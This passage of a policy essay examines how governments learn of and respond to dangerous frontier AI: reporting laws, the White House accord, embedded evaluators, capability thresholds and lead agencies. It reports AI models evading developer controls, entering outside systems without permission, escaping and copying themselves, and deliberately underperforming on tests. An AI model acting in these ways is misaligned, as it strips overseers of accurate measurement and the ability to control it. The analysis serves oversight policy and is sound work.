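Article 55 applies to the companies that make the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 73 applies to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the company responsible has often built its product on another company's model. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 will have little practical effect until those rules apply. The postponement does not affect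 Article 55, which already applies.

A voluntary code of practice makes Article 55's vague deadline specific. Companies that sign it promise to submit a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

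The definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy the best model in California, and the developer would have no duty under this law to report it until somebody got hurt, when officials would have already lost time in which they might have limited the damage.

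One of SB 53's categories doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so whether the law covered it would depend largely on that wording. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July, so people learned of it regardless of whether it met the definition. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists other disclosures, including an incident at Meta and four cases in which Anthropic's models got into outside systems without permission. It is encouraging that companies have disclosed such incidents, but a government can't tell from these disclosures how many incidents remain undisclosed.

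Some reporting duties apply before anything goes wrong. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The EU requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. These duties are the closest thing in law to an early warning. But the company writes its own summary, and the number of training operations is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do.

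The penalties also differ enormously. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about ten minutes of revenue, while a fine of three per cent of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion. The California fine would hardly matter to such a company, although the lawsuit and the press coverage might.

### The White House accord

The main federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended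 the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

The text, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as in use. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking into systems.
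2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the control teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is supposed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board review is weaker, as the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same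 January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The accord states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

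If the companies keep their promises, they will produce much of the information that a government needs, including findings from the training period, long before release. But the reports go to the board, and nothing from any of the four layers goes to the government. In January an official might be able to confirm that all six companies have hired an auditor without knowing anything the auditors have found. If the task force asks for the findings, the companies can refuse.

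People in the auditing business also complain that anybody might call themselves an AI auditor. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), one auditor argues that the accord needs rules for the profession, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper and less careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, likewise asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from such rules. But the worry is reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

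### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access an employee has, and cited the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The company is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

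Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, desks and access to the company's internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, the company had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers that something had been redacted and whether its conclusions relied heavily on the redacted material.

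The same risk report shows how much a redaction can hide. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but a minister who read only that sentence would have had a more reassuring picture than the company did. The summaries that California requires could have the same weakness.

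OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay of a few weeks could make a warning useless, though it does little harm to a periodic review.

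In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR is too closely tied to the company, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. METR's 11-week study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR takes no payment for assessments, though it accepts access and free use of models. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

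SE Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor works for the state and can't be removed by the bank, whereas METR works for itself and is at Anthropic by invitation. The resident inspectors that Wasil and colleagues had in mind, modelled on those at American nuclear plants, would report to the government, so embedded evaluators do not fill that role, however good their access. But the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it looks weaker since November, when METR published its view that the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

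The government mostly learns what these evaluators find when everybody else does. One exception is the written testimony on the Hugging Face break-in that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate in September.

### Employees and intelligence agencies

Researchers at an AI company often notice a new ability before anybody has designed a test for it. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that officials regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps every month. The officials would ask which abilities had most impressed or worried the researchers, how much AI was speeding up their work, and what they thought of the company's safety plans. Officials would also learn something if several people at the same company became unusually vague about a project.

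Interviews and hotlines only work if employees are willing to speak up. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposes a secure line to a government body for employees whose company breaks its own safety commitments or threatens national security. Employees who use it would be protected from retaliation and possibly compensated, since their careers are likely to suffer. CNAS also wants Congress to strengthen whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who notices a problem while making a model faster.

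Wasil and colleagues also propose training hotline staff. They suggest adding AI specialists to existing hotlines, such as those run by the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, which would be quicker than setting up a new one.

Without a company's help, intelligence agencies may learn of a foreign government's plan to steal a model, and they can watch for unusually large purchases of AI chips. Neither kind of information reveals much about what a trained model can do. A huge new data centre, for example, might be used to train a breakthrough model or to answer customers' routine questions.

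### Voluntary access or legal duties

The best argument for voluntary access is speed. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in September 2026 and announced them in October, while New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it in December 2025. Companies can also change a voluntary arrangement as they learn what evaluators need, which is much harder with a statute. Staff may speak more frankly to somebody who can't fine their employer, and a company that trusts its evaluators can show them trade secrets it would fight in court to keep from a regulator.

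Governments can offer information in return. CSET notes that they hold intelligence about hackers and classified data on weapons, which companies need to test their models properly. The US nuclear security agency already evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. If companies came to think that any conversation could lead to enforcement action, this exchange might stop.

Voluntary access depends on the company wanting to give it, and a careless company, or one with something to hide, is the least likely to offer it. Competition makes this worse, and CNAS reports that voluntary sharing with the US government already faces hurdles. Companies can also withdraw access when it matters most. A legal duty applies to reluctant and willing companies alike, so it keeps the willing ones from being put at a disadvantage by their openness.

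CNAS proposes that the White House's science office draft a plan now for compulsory information sharing and testing, in case voluntary measures prove inadequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, would help write it. Having the plan ready would save months in an emergency, but someone would still have to decide that voluntary sharing had failed, and a government that isn't getting the information it needs may be slow to notice.

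CSET proposes that companies publish the document that sets out how their models should behave, enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether they follow their own safety policies, and who has access to the most powerful abilities. Companies could share more sensitive information, such as incidents and a model's hacking skills, in confidence with a body such as CAISI, which would pass it to the agencies that need it. CSET is uneasy about this secrecy because, although it might give officials time to respond, it would also keep the public from responding and could cause mistrust abroad.

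The two approaches suit different kinds of information. A company can report in a few lines, without revealing trade secrets, that someone has stolen a model's weights, that an agent has escaped, or that a model has failed a dangerous-capability test before internal use. Making such reports compulsory would do little harm, and there is a good case for dropping SB 53's condition that a theft must injure somebody before it has to be reported. Measuring how much AI speeds up research takes more cooperation. METR relied on help from Anthropic's staff for its estimate, and a statute probably could not compel help of that quality. A law could still require companies to admit evaluators and let them send their unredacted findings to the government in confidence. Neither the accord nor the companies' current agreements are known to guarantee this.

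## Setting the thresholds that start government action

Officials who learn of a dangerous new model still have to decide whether to act. They will usually have incomplete evidence and little time, and the company may argue that they are exaggerating the danger. If-then commitments let a government make most of that decision beforehand. For example, it might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, every DNA supplier must screen its orders.

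Nobody has to predict when this will happen. A minister who expects such a model next year and a colleague who expects it in 2045 can both agree to the commitment, since the colleague thinks it will require nothing for decades. Mengesha and colleagues describe these tests as tripwires rather than forecasts. The wording of a threshold matters a great deal because, as they warn, people who agree on one can still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. They add that such disputes have blocked joint action on climate change.

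### What a usable threshold contains

A usable threshold has an observable measure, a person who declares that it has been met, a fixed action and a time limit. The invented example below uses a hacking test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which a model tries to take over a simulated company network.

| Part | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | A model has dangerous hacking abilities | A model takes over the test network at least once in ten attempts, within a fixed computing budget |
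| Person | The government | The head of the institute, or a named deputy |
| Action | Appropriate steps | Hospitals and power companies must install all outstanding security updates |
| Time limit | Promptly | Two days to declare the threshold met, then 30 days to install the updates |

The computing budget belongs in the measure because models hack better when they can work for longer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites gains of up to 59% when testers let models use ten times as much text, with no sign of a plateau. A model that fails on a small budget may therefore succeed on a large one.

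It is also worth deciding what happens if the named person does nothing. Declaring an emergency is unpleasant, and there is nearly always a reason to wait for another test. A government could provide that the action begins automatically after two days unless a minister cancels it in writing. (What the law allows officials to order is a separate problem.)

### Why company thresholds are not enough

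The leading companies already have thresholds that a government could copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies have published or announced policies on testing and controlling their most capable models. These policies differ, even among the three best-known developers, so a government would have to choose which to copy.

| Company | Threshold for hacking | Threshold for automating AI research |
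|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Progress at double the expected rate, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with major attacks to cause additional harm "at severe scale" | Progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates |
| OpenAI | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities. Critical: does much harder versions of this without human help | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

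Anthropic's policy used to list hacking as a possible threshold but left the exact level for later. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the category without setting a level. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the institute's network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI rated it High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the network in six of ten attempts, but this triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but its policy had no hacking threshold to require them.

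Even a threshold that stays in place can turn out to be of little use. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is whether a model would "significantly help" certain groups make biological weapons. In April 2026 the company wrote that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. It added that this was not the kind of risk it was worried about and that it would probably revise the wording. The new wording may well be an improvement, but a government that had copied the old wording into law would be stuck with it.

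A company's threshold binds only that company. California penalises a developer for breaking its own published policy, so a firm with a weak policy is unlikely to be penalised. Companies also have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which they did worst on their commitments to protect model weights.

Anterola and colleagues looked for a minimum standard that all three companies could accept, and found one for automated research. The companies' different wordings are closer than they look. At double the usual rate, a company makes two years of progress in one year, a gain of 12 months. At five times the usual rate, it makes 15 months of progress in three months, also a gain of 12 months. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common threshold of progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

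Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's best score on an index of many tests rose from 145 to 161, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times. This was above Anthropic's factor of two, although Anthropic's criterion covers a full year's progress and also depends on whether automation was the cause. The proposal's inventors acknowledge another weakness, that a company could delay a release to avoid crossing the threshold.

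### Thresholds for incidents

Some thresholds have to respond to events rather than test scores. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Officials ask, in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is this type of incident excluded, as military ones might be?
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control?
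4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that officials should assess them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If the harm was narrowly avoided, did the incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

A yes to the third question triggers escalation directly, even if nobody has been hurt. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. Escalating without evidence of harm matters because a developer may detect the theft of its model but never learn what the thief does with it.

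The team tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to a milder alert and three to no response. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, and less well on harms that build up slowly. The paper classes the spread of a large number of non-consensual sexual deepfakes as severe when the images are counted together, but also reports that the incident did not reach the severe level in any single category of harm. The result seems to depend partly on the assessors' judgement.

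Some harms are ongoing and have no clear starting point. OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Declaring an emergency at that level would make the emergency permanent, but without a declaration officials may never look at the problem. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks handle fraud. Banks expect some every month and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. This approach would require companies to count the same harms in the same way, which they don't yet do.

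### How sure officials need to be

Most alarms will be uncertain, so a government also needs to decide how likely a danger must be before acting. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss if it is real and nobody acts, r the share of that loss a measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure.

If the government waits, its expected loss is pL. If it acts, it pays C whether or not the alarm is real, and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. Acting is better when

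C + p(1 − r)L < pL, which simplifies to p × r × L > C.

The threshold is p = C / (rL), where p is the probability of an attack, C is the cost of acting, r is the share of the loss that acting would avert, and L is the loss from an attack. Suppose an attack would cause $100 billion in losses, and suspending public access to a model would avert 30% of them at a cost of $1.5 billion. The threshold is then 1.5 / (0.3 × 100), or 5%. When the probability is exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 alarms would be false. A government that follows this rule will often look foolish, so it should warn the public in advance to expect false alarms.

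Different measures deserve different thresholds. These figures are also invented, with the same loss of $100 billion:

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send specialists to the company | $3 million | 1% | 0.3% |
| Suspend public access to the model | $1.5 billion | 30% | 5% |
| Shut down the data centres that run it | $20 billion | 50% | 40% |

The government should also check that each step's added benefit justifies its added cost, given the steps it has already taken. If it has already suspended access, the shutdown prevents another 20% of the loss and costs another $18.5 billion, so it is worth doing only if the alarm is more than 92% likely to be real.

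The rule leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. Suppose a week's investigation would show for certain whether the alarm is real, but suspending access a week later would avert 25% of the loss instead of 30%. Investigating first is then better unless p is above 23%. If the delay would cut the share averted to 5%, the threshold for acting at once falls back to about 6%. So a government should act sooner on an escaped model that is copying itself than on one still in a test environment.

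L is also hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime, without counting any benefit to defenders. Much of the estimate consists of their own illustrative guesses, and it scales with the existing cost of cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The threshold for our $1.5 billion measure would be 37% at the low end of that range and under 4% at the high end. The companies have some of the best evidence for narrowing the range, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, points out that rules based on such thresholds give them more reason to submit low estimates, so regulators may need to make their own.

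The rule fails for human extinction, because a large enough L justifies almost any measure at almost any probability. It also leaves out who bears the burden, whether officials might abuse the power, and whether people will still listen after several false alarms.

### How early the alarm must sound

Even a correct alarm is useless if the response takes too long. Suppose that a measured ability doubles every d months and that a protective measure takes m months to put in place. During those months the ability will grow by a factor of 2^(m/d). To be ready in time, the government has to start when the ability is at

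2^(−m/d) of the dangerous level.

If an AI ability doubles every four months and a government measure takes 12 months to put in place, the ability will double three times before the measure is ready. Work on the measure must therefore start when the ability reaches one eighth of the dangerous level. For instance, if the danger begins when AI can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, work should start when AI can complete five-hour tasks, which many people will think is far too soon.

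The doubling time can change. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could handle doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a measure takes a year to put in place, a government should start when AI reaches 35% of the dangerous level under the older estimate, but at 17% under the newer one. If the newer estimate is right, a government that waits until 35% would have about seven months instead of the 12 it needs.

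One example is the AI Security Institute's small test network, The Last Ones, which requires an attacker to complete 32 steps. The institute thinks this would take a person about 20 hours. The network had no active defences, as The Decoder notes in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (on a smaller budget) | 0 of 10 |
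| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 (3 of 10 in the first report) |

Officials who counted completed steps would have seen the ability growing for months before the first full takeover in April. Anterola and colleagues still propose the first full takeover as the minimum trigger for extra safeguards, because it is hard to dispute. That trigger would work poorly for measures that take a long time to put in place.

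By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no deliberately planted way in. The institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). This was only eight months after the first success on the small network, so a 12-month programme that began in April would still have had four months to run.

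The December result doesn't show that anyone can now break into a real company. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The choice of test also matters. GPT-6 Astra also beat Zero Energy, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved none of the "Elite" challenges in a different set of hacking tests. A government that had used those challenges as its threshold would not have acted yet.

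Governments could set two thresholds, one for preparing and one for acting. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The paper also describes a helpful part of the EU's code of practice, under which companies estimate when their models might pass the highest level of risk they have defined.

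### The dispute over perplexity

Since individual tests go out of date quickly, OpenAI has proposed a more general measure. During the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are, so lower is better. A perplexity of two means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss.

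*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's figures and argues that companies should use perplexity to compare models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's data reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

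Perplexity has an advantage over the computing thresholds now in law, because it also falls when a company finds a more efficient way to train. It may also give an early sign that a trend has changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

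Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

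Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. They still think the limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into smaller pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece. Measuring perplexity per character would fix that.

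Perplexity looks more useful as a reason to run tests earlier than as a trigger for a particular measure. A sudden fall suggests that new abilities are coming, but a government can't tell from it whether to contact hospitals or DNA suppliers. Steady perplexity doesn't rule out new abilities either, as o3 shows.

### Models that suspect a test

Thresholds that rely on tests are reliable only if the model does its best. A model that suspects it is being tested may hold back and score below its real ability. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts with biological work, Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of a warning level of 2. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues say that this could be chance, since the trials were small, but that Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial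 and underperformed.

The lead-time rule gives a rough idea of how much warning time a government would lose if a model held back in tests. If the model shows only half of its ability, the alarm sounds one doubling late. With a doubling time of four months, a government that needed 12 months would have eight. To make up for this, it would have to set the alarm at one sixteenth of the dangerous level instead of one eighth. This correction is a guess, because nobody knows how much a given model is holding back. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as they improve.

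Deliberately underperforming on a test can only make a model look less capable than it is. Officials can therefore treat a success, such as breaking into a well-defended network, as proof that the model has that capability. They should treat a failure as provisional, since the model may be either incapable or deliberately underperforming, and check it against other evidence, such as real incidents and the speed of the company's own research.

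Governments could also reverse the burden of proof, so that a measure begins unless the company can rule out the danger. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. But ruling out a danger becomes harder as models get better at detecting tests. Nearly every new model might meet such a threshold, so it suits only measures that a government could sustain for years.

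## Deciding who acts and which legal powers they have

Once a model crosses a threshold, someone has to take charge. Suppose a developer tells the government that an agent has left its test environment and is copying itself to rented computers. The police might treat this as a crime, the cybersecurity agency as a hack, and the technology ministry as a faulty product. Each could reasonably wait for another to take the lead while the agent kept copying itself.

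Until 1959, critical intelligence took about nine and a half hours to reach the White House. The US government then introduced CRITIC, a system that sends an urgent message to every recipient at once and overrides less important traffic. Within a year, the delay fell to under an hour. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests a similar channel for reports of dangerous capabilities inside a government AI project. It would be just as useful for calls from private companies, provided everyone knows which office will answer.

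### Choosing the lead body

Governments have four obvious candidates for the lead body.

| Lead body | For | Against | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence office | Works round the clock and knows about foreign hackers | Used to secrecy, when hospitals and the public may need to know quickly | Office of the US Director of National Intelligence |
| Technology ministry | Knows the companies and employs AI specialists | Often has to promote the industry too, and cannot instruct other ministries | The UK's DSIT |
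| Emergency agency | Has practice in coordinating a response to disasters | Has few AI specialists and may wait for visible damage | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Cabinet office | Can get a quick decision from the head of government | Has little technical knowledge and many other crises to handle | The UK's Cabinet Office |

A cabinet office looks like the best default choice to lead the response to an AI emergency. The emergency could involve the police, hospitals, power companies and foreign governments at once, and only an office close to the head of government can settle disputes between ministries. It would need to borrow specialists from the technology ministry, ideally people it already knows.

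Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis. That makes sense for the later stages, but officials often won't know the class at first. If computers fail at several hospitals, the cause might be criminals, a foreign state or an escaped AI agent. A government therefore also needs one office that takes every call and hands the case to the lead institution when the cause is clear.

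Responsibility for AI emergencies is currently rather scattered. In the UK, DSIT keeps the risk register that includes loss of control of AI, while the Cabinet Office runs most emergency planning. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, an American company might have to report it to California's emergency office, the EU's AI Office and, from January, a New York financial regulator. None of the reporting laws lets the office that receives the report order a data centre to stop running the AI.

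### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy as head of the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group's other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

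This arrangement could work well in an emergency because it combines an intelligence office's secret information with a cabinet office's access to the president. But the members named so far include no one from the Department of Homeland Security, which handles domestic disasters, or from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, the government's AI testing body.

The Force is supposed to plan for AI-enabled threats and also to prevent overregulation. Those aims will sometimes conflict, because a serious plan for a dangerous model may well require a new legal power. The Force also has little time. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, so its deadline is around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on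 risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks to biosecurity, and risks from models that developers fail to control.

The Force's main public achievement so far is a set of deadlines, agreed with AI companies on 3 December, for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord". A request from people who report to the president carries some weight, but a task force has only the legal powers its members' agencies already have. Clayton can direct the collection of intelligence on foreign hackers, and Ferguson's commission can sue a company that deceives its customers. Neither has an obvious power to make a developer switch off a dangerous agent.

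Emergencies will continue after February, so the most useful thing the Force could do by then may be to name a permanent lead body and list the powers that body lacks.

### The Pentagon's plans for AGI

Congress separately told the Pentagon to think about AGI. Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act, whose text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the members include the deputy heads of the armed services. Their tasks include:

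- forecasting which technologies might lead to AGI
- assessing what adversaries are doing, including any attempt to build AGI
- writing a policy for adopting and controlling AI more advanced than any that exists
- working out how commanders can keep the ability to override it.

The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

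It is unclear how much of this has happened. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign as of 30 June that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that the committee had met. This doesn't prove the Pentagon missed the deadline, because the law doesn't require it to announce either event. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a briefing on its plans within 60 days.

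Basumallik and colleagues see a real chance that the committee will become a formality. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, and it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members already have demanding jobs and may send subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but leaves the hard disagreements unresolved. But similar committees have helped push the Pentagon to act on software and autonomous systems, and this one would have 11 months after the report to put its findings into practice.

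The law also leaves AGI undefined. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier version defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Kraus also describes a Pentagon AI strategy that favours speed and accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its developers intend. If the committee takes its duties seriously, it might have to argue against its own department's strategy.

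The committee will have no power over AI companies, since section 1535 covers the Pentagon's own use of AI and threats from adversaries. A June 2026 proposal comes closer to emergency planning. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, asked the House to add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the 2027 defence bill. The Pentagon's AI office would run exercises on AGI crises, write plans for working with developers and data centre owners, and list the legal authorities and staff it lacked. At least half of the initiative's technical staff would need a graduate education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field.

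To become law, the amendment would have to be added to the House bill and then survive negotiations with the Senate. Its list of missing authorities would be useful whatever happens to the rest of the amendment, because people need to know a power is missing before they can ask Congress for it.

### A ladder of powers

A lead body should be able to start with a mild measure and move to a harsher one if that fails. The table gives one or two laws for each step, some of them proposed or untested.

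| Power | Law | Who may use it | Safeguard | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | EU AI Act | European Commission | Companies can challenge fines in court | May not cover tests before a model goes on sale |
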